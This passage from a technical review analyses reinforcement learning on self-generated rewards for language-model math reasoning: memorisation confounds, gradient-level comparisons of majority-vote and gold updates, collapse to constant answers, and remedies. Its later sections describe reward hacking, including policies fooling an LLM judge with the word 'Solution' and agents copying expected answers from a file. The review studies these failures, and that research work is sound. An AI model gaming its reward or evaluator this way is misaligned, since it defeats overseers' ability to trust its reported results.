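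The problem extends beyond MATH-500. The same Qwen model completed 42 percent of AMC problems and 20 percent of AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025. This fits Shao and colleagues' results, in which wrong and random rewards both raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while rewards other than gold labels changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it couldn't have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its score until it exceeded the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding the opposite of the correct result quickly ruined the model.

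The researchers conclude that memorisation is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500. Their test supports this, but it changed more than memorisation. Exact matches are rare on these expressions, so they based the correct reward on how close the answer was. If the right result is 200, an answer of 210 earns 0.475, which gives the model much more information than a reward of 0 or 1 would. A change in reasoning style also has less scope to help with long decimal arithmetic. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which simple recall of the answers can't explain.

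*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the source of the effect inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall during training on spurious rewards. To select problems for these tests, it treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model had really learned to solve would also meet that criterion, so the selection assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

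### What a benchmark gain is worth

A large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a self-generated reward improved its reasoning. This problem affects the best-known results of Zuo and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. It also affects the corrected answers of He and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 series.

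Training with correct labels can produce the same kind of gain. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.0 points, almost exactly the gain Shao and colleagues got from coin-flip rewards. The puzzles were unrelated to competition mathematics, so most of the ability behind the gain must have been in the model already.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted labels from 0 to 90 percent. Llama models learning mathematics and Qwen models learning graph puzzles generalised worse once half the labels were wrong. Qwen models were less affected in mathematics and science, where they had more relevant training beforehand. Llama's reward rose about equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Tolerance of wrong labels seems to depend heavily on what the model has learned before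 reinforcement learning starts.

The early gains still have value, because a model that reliably uses its best method is more useful than one that doesn't. TTRL also raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points in Zuo and colleagues' tests. But attributing a gain to the majority vote requires a control run with random rewards, and ideally a second model family and test problems newer than the models' training data.

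### One update from many prompts

Wilson and colleagues compared the parameter updates produced by rewards based on majority votes and on gold labels. Benchmark scores can't establish whether the model learns the same thing from both. Comparing the updates avoids the problem of memorised test questions, but it can't determine whether either update improves reasoning.

Each training step uses a batch of $B$ prompts. The contribution of prompt $i$ is its prompt gradient $g_i$, and the update $G$ is the sum of these:

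$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of the $j$-th of $n$ rollouts. Only the advantages depend on the reward. Wilson and colleagues could therefore store a compressed gradient for each response once, and then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

If the majority answer to a prompt is right, the gold label and the vote give identical rewards and the same prompt gradient. The difference between the two updates comes entirely from prompts with a wrong majority:

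$$E = G_{\text{mv}} - G_{\text{gold}} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong majority}} \big(g_i^{\text{mv}} - g_i^{\text{gold}}\big).$$

A wrong label has little influence on the model's output for its own prompt. When Wilson and colleagues moved Qwen3-1.7B-Base slightly along one prompt's gradient, the output for that prompt changed less than twice as much as when they used a different prompt's gradient. In batches of 64 or 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its output, and the rest came from the other prompts.

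In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those prompts. The improvement came from the other prompts in the batch, which contributed almost exactly as much as they would have under gold labels.

Sharpening by itself entrenches the first majority answer, but a batch update can overturn it, which could explain the results that a theory of single prompts can't. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority on 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems where its majority had been wrong. That is 20 percent, compared with 7 percent that change from simply drawing new samples. Only 3 of 68 correct majorities became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come through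 the shared parameters. Wilson and colleagues checked that the problems hardly overlapped with their own training set, but the model could have seen them in pretraining.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

A majority-vote update can differ from the gold update in length and in direction. Wilson and colleagues separate the two by writing

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the share of the gold update that the majority vote fails to deliver. The *misdirection*, $R_\perp$, is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of the gold update.

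Suppose the gold update moves the parameters 10 units east, and the majority-vote update moves them 8 units east and 6 north. The shrinkage is then 0.2 and the misdirection 0.6. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.64+0.36}} = 0.8.$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Shrinkage is fairly harmless because it acts like a lower learning rate. If the updates were shrunk but not misdirected, the model would still move in the right direction, only more slowly.

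### Why unrelated errors cancel

How much misdirection remains in a large batch depends on the directions of the errors. If 100 errors of length 1 all point in the same direction, their sum has length 100. If they are all at right angles to each other, which is possible in a space with billions of dimensions, their sum has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$ by Pythagoras' theorem.

In a simplified batch, every prompt contributes 1 unit in the gold direction. One prompt in four has a wrong majority, which adds an error of 4 units at right angles to that direction. The table compares errors that are unrelated to one another with errors that all point the same way.

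| Prompts | Gold signal | Unrelated errors, total | Cosine with gold | Shared errors, total | Cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.89 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 0.97 | 64 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 256 | 32 | 0.99 | 256 | 0.71 |

The share of wrong labels is the same in every row. The signal grows in proportion to the batch size. Unrelated errors grow only as the square root of the batch size, so a large enough batch makes them negligible compared with the signal. Shared errors grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative effect.

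Real prompt gradients lie between these extremes. If $s$ is their typical length (the root mean square) and $\bar\rho$ their average alignment, which is close to the average cosine between pairs, then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

The sum of the gradients from $B$ prompts grows as $\sqrt{B}$ in small batches, and begins to grow in proportion to $B$ once $B$ passes about $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average alignment between the prompts' gradients. For gold gradients on Qwen3-4B-Base, $\bar\rho$ was 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority, so the shared part of the signal begins to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 prompts, well below the 256 used in training.

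The alignment of the majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004. A random reward, which should have no shared direction, gave values between 0.0003 and 0.0007 on the same responses. In a second test, the total error grew almost exactly with the square root of the batch size, which is also consistent with the errors having no shared direction. In this model at least, the mistakes behind wrong majorities seem largely specific to each problem.

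### The comparison on five models

Even two gold updates don't point the same way if they come from different prompts, because each contains a lot of prompt-specific noise. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two halves and calculated three cosines between updates from opposite halves: $X$ between majority vote and gold, $Y$ between gold and gold, and $Z$ between majority vote and majority vote. The corrected cosine is

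$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

The noise in the two halves is independent. The noise makes every update longer, which lowers all three cosines, but the division cancels this effect. The result is an estimate of the cosine in an unlimited batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or almost exactly 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
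|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error. On all five models, the data are consistent with the expected majority-vote update pointing in the gold direction. The evidence is much stronger for the smallest Qwen model than for the Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval extends down to a cosine of 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

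These figures leave out prompts on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong. Such prompts add nothing to the gold update, but a majority vote often pushes the model toward one of several wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073), so they found no clear change in the direction of the expected update. But in the actual batch, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. Real training includes these prompts, so it is somewhat noisier than the main comparison suggests.

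The comparison also can't detect the effect that Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping, because clipping is inactive when the trainer samples the responses. Wilson and colleagues' random reward has no expected direction, but a run with random rewards can still improve a Qwen model through the later updates on the same responses.

### Errors that share a direction

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold labels for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. They either flipped rewards at random or flipped the same share based on length, taking the reward away from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. They also measured several rewards that need no gold labels.

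| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, with flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, with flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
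| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random left the update's direction unchanged. Random flips only shrink the expected update, here by a factor of $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, in line with Gupta and Joshi's result for random errors. Flipping the same share according to response length turned the update about 73 degrees away from the gold direction, because the length rule favours short responses to every prompt. When 31 percent of labels were flipped by length, the update pointed slightly against the gold direction.

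Certainty rewards and the learned reward model also favour one kind of response everywhere, and their intervals lie below 1 (the paper gives no interval for unadjusted self-certainty). The shortfall is small on this model but larger on some others. After adjusting for length, self-certainty scored 0.79 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.76 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that training on self-certainty gave the smaller Llama model almost none of the benefit of gold labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-certainty scored only 0.54 before the adjustment and 0.96 after it, so most of the shortfall there came from a preference about length.

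Once errors share a direction, their rate matters a great deal, so Wilson and colleagues' summary of their result, "Error coherence, not error rate", is accurate only for unrelated errors. The alignment of the length-based errors was about the same at all three rates, while the cosine fell from 0.77 to −0.13. The outcome also depends on how large the errors are and how they relate to the gold direction. The learned reward model's errors were at least as aligned as the length-based ones, yet its update was only about 11 degrees off.

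Majority voting had a low error rate in this test as well. On prompts where the model sometimes succeeded, only 7.5 percent of the rewards from voting were wrong. The results with random flips suggest that a higher error rate would do little harm if the errors remained unrelated, but they don't show that a weaker model's errors would be unrelated.

### From matching updates to collapse

If majority votes and gold labels push a model in the same direction, it isn't obvious why only training on majority votes collapses. Part of the explanation is that Wilson and colleagues studied only the start of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps and reported results up to step 20, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600 steps.

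Over those 20 steps, the cosine between the updates, measured on the same 256 prompts, rose from 0.898 to 0.972 because misdirection halved. The rise wasn't steady. At step 10, the gold updates agreed with each other less than usual, and this happened again in a run with a different random seed. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for it.

The two runs had nevertheless begun to separate. These are the results on MATH-500:

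| Measure | Gain with majority vote | Gain with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | +0.237 | +0.262 |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 responses | +0.026 | +0.099 |

The majority-vote run got about 90 percent of the gold run's gain in single-response accuracy but only a quarter of its gain in majority-answer accuracy. Its maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772, while the gold run's reached 0.845. The model mostly learned from majority voting to give its existing majority answer more often. The gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run but hardly changed in the gold run.

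Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap at step 10, although the uncertainty was large enough that the remaining gap could have been due to chance. A larger batch might be expected to narrow the gap if it came from unrelated errors within each update. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the cause must be something that the misdirection of single steps doesn't capture.

One possible explanation lies in how errors build up from step to step. If the errors of successive updates were unrelated, their sum would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Over the nine steps from 3 to 11, the sum grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, compared with 0.540 when the researchers gave each step's error a random sign. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.005$). The average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001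 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates.

A rough calculation suggests that this build-up wouldn't cause collapse if it continued at the same rate. With an average cosine of 0.03, the shared part of the errors would dominate after about 33 steps, and the total error would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. But the gold signal also grows in proportion, and its steps are much better aligned. The error in a single step was between a quarter and two-thirds as long as the gold update, but over a long run the accumulated error would level off at roughly 7 to 17 percent of the accumulated gold signal. For the model to collapse, the errors must become much more alike later in training, or the gold signal must fade.

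Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when many prompts share an error, such as a common misconception, or when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate. The second prediction fits poorly with He and colleagues' experiments, in which a model trained on the same 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, while runs on larger sets failed. The model probably avoided collapse because rollouts on a small set soon become unanimous, after which they produce no further updates or errors.

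Giving the same answer to every problem would be an extreme case of a shared error. This is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues didn't study a run that collapsed. At the start of training, the wrong majority answers to different problems are different numbers, reached by different mistakes, and the training updates toward them largely cancel. If the answer 1 starts to win the majority vote on many unrelated problems, each of those votes rewards the same behaviour, writing 1 whatever the question.

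It might not take many such votes. Suppose a batch has 100 wrong majorities, each with an error of length 1. If ten of those errors push in the same direction, toward the answer 1, their sum has length 10. The other 90, if unrelated, have a sum of length about 9.5. The gold signal from the rest of the batch would still oppose the habit at first, but every problem that adopts the answer 1 strengthens the shared push and removes a correct vote or an unrelated error. The shared parameter in Ding's mathematical model produces the same feedback.

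Researchers could test the inference by repeating Wilson and colleagues' measurements on a run known to collapse. If the inference is right, the alignment between the errors of different prompts should rise well above the level seen with a random reward before accuracy on held-out problems falls.

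## Trials of remedies

A policy that answers 1 to every problem earns the maximum majority-vote reward. A change to the training method that leaves this true can only delay the collapse, because the incentive remains. Most of the remedies researchers have tried are of this kind, though some delay the collapse long enough to be useful. A few others remove the incentive to give a constant answer.

### Stopping in time

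With early stopping, the trainer regularly tests the model on a small set of problems with known answers and keeps the version that scored best. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, for these tests. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set they used, so the version chosen on the 170 problems was also close to the best on the others. Peak accuracy was roughly twice the starting accuracy and about 75 percent of what training with gold labels eventually reached.

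A set of that size can reveal a collapse but not the exact peak in accuracy. If a model solves 30 percent of 170 problems, answering each once, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The need for labels is a bigger limitation. To train a model on questions that nobody can answer, a trainer would have to test it on easier ones and hope that accuracy on both peaks at the same time. Shafayat and colleagues' result doesn't show whether it would, because they trained and tested on the same kind of competition mathematics.

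Early stopping does not change the reward. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse after more than two passes through the data, even on the easier MATH problems, where shorter runs had looked safe.

Gentler training settings can also delay collapse. He and colleagues delayed it considerably for three certainty rewards (token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole response) by raising the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes rollouts more varied. With self-certainty, the same change kept the policy from settling and lowered its scores. A KL penalty helped little with any of the certainty rewards. He and colleagues argue that such penalties suit a fixed reward and can't stabilise training when the reward changes along with the policy.

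### Easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard problems speed up the collapse, so they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by the starting model's success rate, which requires gold labels, or without labels, by how often the model's most common answer appeared among 32 responses.

The model did not collapse during three passes over either subset. Three passes take about 1,100 steps at the researchers' usual 16 problems per step, whereas accuracy when training on the full set had peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The final scores were comparable to those from training on all of DAPO with gold labels. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy subsets, even though the researchers had chosen those subsets using a different model.

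The majority-vote reward on the easy problems soon rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. Shafayat and colleagues think this left the model with too little signal to learn to exploit the reward. They trained with RLOO, which is related to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share $p$ of the rollouts give the majority answer, the size of a problem's update is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when half the rollouts agree and 0.09 when 90 percent do, so training slows a lot but doesn't stop.

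A constant answer would still earn the maximum reward on easy problems, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could lead to collapse. The method also discards the hard two-thirds of the data, for which labels are hardest to get.

### Fewer problems

He et al. tested the effect of training set size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 problems per step and 600 steps in every run.

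| Problems in the set | Times the model saw each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

The three smallest sizes were each run with three random seeds. None of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs on 512 did.

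Shafayat and colleagues had suggested that a large dataset causes collapse by constantly supplying fresh problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had seen everything in the 512-problem set after 16 steps.

A better explanation may be how soon the votes become unanimous. With 32 problems, every problem appears in every step, so the rollouts soon agree and the updates shrink away. With 512 problems, each one appears only every 16 steps, and updates from the others keep changing the shared parameters in between. Ding's mathematical model produces its critical number of problems in much the same way.

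He and colleagues argue that the model did not collapse because a small set changes it only locally. Their evidence is a twofold difference in KL divergence, which seems small for the difference between a healthy model and a collapsed one. The lower divergence could also be a result of the updates fading out, rather than the reason the model did not collapse.

These results make test-time training look fairly safe. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all 40 in every step. Its scores on those problems and on AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off, whereas scores in a run on DAPO with the same batch size rose and then fell. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

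Training on a small dataset has the effect of early stopping but needs no labels. The policy could still earn the maximum reward by answering 1 to all 40 problems, but it settles on a separate answer to each problem first.

The drawback is that learning also stops. In Shafayat and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the test questions did only modestly better than a majority vote from the untrained model. The improvement was larger on larger test sets, which are also closer to the sizes at which He and colleagues saw collapse.

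Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied prompts, because unrelated errors cancel out. The dataset experiments suggest nearly the opposite. The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps, too few to show the late failure that small datasets avoid.

### Labels from a frozen model

A trainer can also take the vote once, from the starting model, and keep those labels throughout training. This removes the incentive for a constant answer but preserves the starting model's mistakes.

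Shafayat and colleagues tried fixed labels with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training was much more stable than with labels from the current policy, and accuracy was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and add instability. The rollouts still have to be fresh, because when He and colleagues trained on stored rollouts, the model lost all its accuracy even with fixed labels.

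Wilson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that labels must come from the current policy. They took the responses that Qwen3-4B-Base gave at step 20 of a majority-vote run and calculated two updates from them, one with the current majority answers as labels and one with those of the starting model:

| Labels | Share of labels that are correct | Share of the gold update delivered | Misdirection |
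|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 35% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Frozen starting model | 33% | 63% | 0.29 |

The frozen labels were almost as accurate but delivered much less of the gold update. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, which concentrates the current policy's votes as training goes on. By definition, no label matches more of the current rollouts than their majority answer. A frozen label may match only a few of them, and if it matches none, every reward is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

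A frozen label can also go out of date. Suppose the starting model mostly answered 12, but after some training five of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 15, and three give 12. The gold label and the current majority are both 15, so either one gives the 15s an advantage of +0.375 and the 12s −0.625. The frozen label is 12, which gives the 15s −0.375 and the 12s +0.625, so training pushes the policy back toward its old mistake.

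The two findings are compatible. Shafayat and colleagues compared the accuracy of whole training runs, while Wilson and colleagues measured a single update from a policy that had trained on current labels, and never trained a model on frozen ones. Most of the difference they found was that frozen labels gave a smaller update, which acts like a lower learning rate. If the figures stayed at 63 and 98 percent, a run with frozen labels would need about 1.6 times as many steps to move equally far in the gold direction. The frozen update also points about 25 degrees away from the gold direction, compared with 14 for the update with current labels. A run of several hundred steps has time to make up for both, especially if the run with current labels is about to collapse.

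There are also reasons to expect frozen labels to fall behind eventually. The further the policy moves from the starting model, the less the old labels match its rollouts. Shafayat and colleagues found frozen labels comparable with majority voting, which on DAPO fell short of gold labels even at its peak. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved even with coin-flip rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

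A third comparison supports this reading. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with labels from a frozen copy of the starting model. The accuracy of these labels stayed nearly flat, while the accuracy of labels from the current policy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. On four mathematics tests, models trained with the frozen copy's labels had average scores about the same as those trained with majority voting or up to 2 points higher, but 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with labels from a teacher that improved during training.

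Frozen labels seem to protect well against collapse but are a poor way to keep improving. Wilson and colleagues' advice to label with the current policy may be right for the first 20 steps but not for the next thousand. None of these studies has tested this by training one model for that long with each kind of label and measuring the updates along the way.

### A teacher that changes slowly

Zhang and colleagues designed their main method as a compromise between frozen and current labels. A second copy of the model, the teacher, answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the policy's own rollouts. After every step, the teacher moves slightly toward the policy:

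$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k,$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ stands for the teacher's parameters after step $k$ and $\theta_k$ for the policy's. The weight $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, it takes about 69 steps for half of a lasting change in the policy to reach the teacher. At 0.9999, it takes about 6,900. The method needs little extra memory, since GRPO already keeps a reference copy of the model for its KL penalty and that copy can serve as the teacher.

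The table gives average accuracy in percent across MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024, calculated from the separate scores that Zhang and colleagues report. DAPO-14k is the English part of DAPO.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B, trained on MATH | Qwen3-8B, trained on DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.2 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
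| Current policy | 58.6 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Frozen starting model | 58.5 | 58.5 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 60.3 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 39.0 |
| Rephrased question | 60.3 | 57.4 | 40.9 | 36.1 |
| Teacher and rephrased question | 59.9 | 61.3 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Gold labels | 60.3 | 65.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 |

The scores for the current policy presumably come from before its collapse. With the slowly updated teacher, training stayed stable on both datasets, and the labels became steadily more accurate.

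The averages overstate how close the method comes to gold labels. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0 percent with the teacher's labels and 87.2 percent with gold ones. But before training, it scored only 27.8 percent on these grade-school problems, against 72.4 percent on the harder MATH-500, so most of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from following the expected format. Without GSM8K, the averages after training on DAPO-14k are 50.4 percent with the teacher's labels and 57.6 percent with gold ones.

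The teacher only delays the incentive to hack the reward. A constant answer earns nothing extra until the teacher gives it too, but the teacher follows the policy, so bad behavior that lasts long enough will reach the labels. How long that takes depends on the schedule. If $\alpha_k$ follows its schedule over a run of 300 steps, about the length of the published DAPO-14k runs, the starting model still makes up about 22 percent of the teacher at the end. Over 3,000 steps, almost nothing of it would remain. The short runs therefore don't establish that a long run would stay stable, although they do improve on ordinary majority voting, which collapsed within the same number of steps.

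### Asking the question in other words

In another version of Co-rewarding, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords every question without changing the mathematics. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other, so rollouts are no longer rewarded for sharing a mistake that depends on the wording. For example, if the majority answer is 12 for the original question and 15 for the reworded one, training rewards the few rollouts that answered 15 to the original or 12 to the reworded question.

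A mistake that doesn't depend on the wording still earns reward. A policy that answers 1 to every question will earn the maximum on both the original and rewritten versions. As one would expect from this, the results depended on the data. Training remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. DAPO's greater difficulty could also explain the difference, and their experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

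Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the cross-labelling matters or the policy just benefits from having twice as many questions. On MATH, adding the rewritten questions to ordinary majority voting raised the average scores by 1.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Llama. Swapping the labels between the two versions added another 0.5 and 0.9 points. More than half of the gain in these scores therefore came from the extra questions, although the paper says that cross-labelling plays a key role.

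### Changing how votes count

Other methods keep the vote but weigh it differently. RLCCF, which He and colleagues include in their survey of these rewards, pools the answers of several models and gives more weight to models that agree with themselves. Let $v_n(a)$ be the number of times model $n$ gives answer $a$. The label is then

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_n c_n\,v_n(a), \qquad c_n = \max_{a'} v_n(a').$$

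Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Weighting votes by each model's consistency can undo that benefit, because a model that has collapsed to a constant answer gets the greatest possible weight. Suppose three models answer a question eight times each. One answers 12 every time, and each of the others gives the correct answer, 15, five times and various wrong answers three times. A plain count gives ten votes for 15 and eight for 12. With the weights, 12 gets $8 \times 8 = 64$ and 15 gets $5 \times 5 + 5 \times 5 = 50$, so the wrong answer wins.

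CoVo, the method from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, looks at the reasoning before the answer. It turns each response into an arrow. The length of the arrow is the consistency of the response's intermediate steps, and its angle is their volatility. The main part of the reward is the length of the average arrow among responses with the same final answer:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}(y_i)\,\big[\cos \mathrm{Vol}(y_i),\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}(y_i)\big]\right\rVert.$$

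Here $G$ counts only the responses with that answer. The reward is high when the individual responses are consistent and their volatilities are similar, because the arrows then point the same way. This should catch a policy that reasons its way to $\tau_0/k$ and then writes 0, as Qwen2.5-3B did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. It might not catch a policy whose reasoning leads toward 0 from the first line, since such reasoning may be consistent.

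The training runs by He and colleagues didn't include RLCCF or CoVo, so their comparison doesn't show whether either one lasts longer than plain voting. Wilson and colleagues measured only one weighted vote, which used self-certainty as the weight. It produced about three times as many wrong rewards as a plain majority vote.

### Bringing in outside evidence

If the problem is that the reward has no source outside the policy, the direct remedy is to add one. He and colleagues point to several that don't need human labels:

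- An existing text can supply the answer. One method, RLP, has the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a document, and rewards it for how much the reasoning improves the prediction.
- The input can serve as the answer. In DuPO, the model has to recover the original input from its own output, and the quality of the reconstruction is the reward.
- A computer can run the check. LADDER tests a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at sampled points, and Absolute Zero runs the programs that the model writes.

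A constant answer fails all of these checks, because documents don't always continue with the same word and nobody can reconstruct different inputs from identical outputs. Other shortcuts may remain. For example, a policy could in principle earn the reconstruction reward by copying parts of the input into its output.

The only experiment that He and colleagues ran with a reward they class as external used the Countdown puzzle, and the judge was still a language model. They cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a system that uses self-verification results as rewards, but note that its implementation differs from theirs. Success with small models on puzzles is therefore weak evidence about self-judgment in a system like DeepSeekMath-V2.

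A trainer can also keep the model's own judgment and combine it with outside evidence, as *AudioRSI* and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* do. Commit-first judging and decoupled approval change how a judge reaches or delivers its verdict, but they don't add evidence that the judge lacks.

Outside evidence does the most to remove the incentive for reward hacking, but it requires something to run, reconstruct or look up. Long proofs in ordinary language and judgments about research plans offer little that can be checked this way, and for such tasks trainers still rely mostly on methods that delay reward hacking.

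## How this differs from hacking an external check

Policies hack external rewards too. One model learned during training to satisfy a judge with a phrase as short as "Solution", and agents in another system copied the expected answers out of a file. These cases help separate failures specific to self-generated rewards from those that come with optimising any imperfect measure.

### Rewards at four distances from the policy

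One way to compare rewards is by how far their source lies from the policy:

1. The policy's own outputs, as with certainty and majority-vote rewards. Every training update can change the reward.
2. The policy's own verdict, as in self-grading.
3. A separate judge model. Training leaves the judge alone, so the policy has to write something that the judge rates highly.
4. A program or a reference answer, as in most RLVR.

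Some arrangements fall between self-generated reward and an external check. A frozen copy of the policy is a separate judge, but it starts with the same blind spots as the policy. A judge model that sees a reference answer falls between an ordinary judge model and a checking program. Access also matters, because a test suite that an agent can edit is hardly more external than a grade the agent writes itself.

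### Judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an RLVR run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting it.

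The researchers then gave ten empty responses of this kind, such as a blank space or a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows the percentage each judge accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
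| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, retrained | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion, which judged well and had few false positives.

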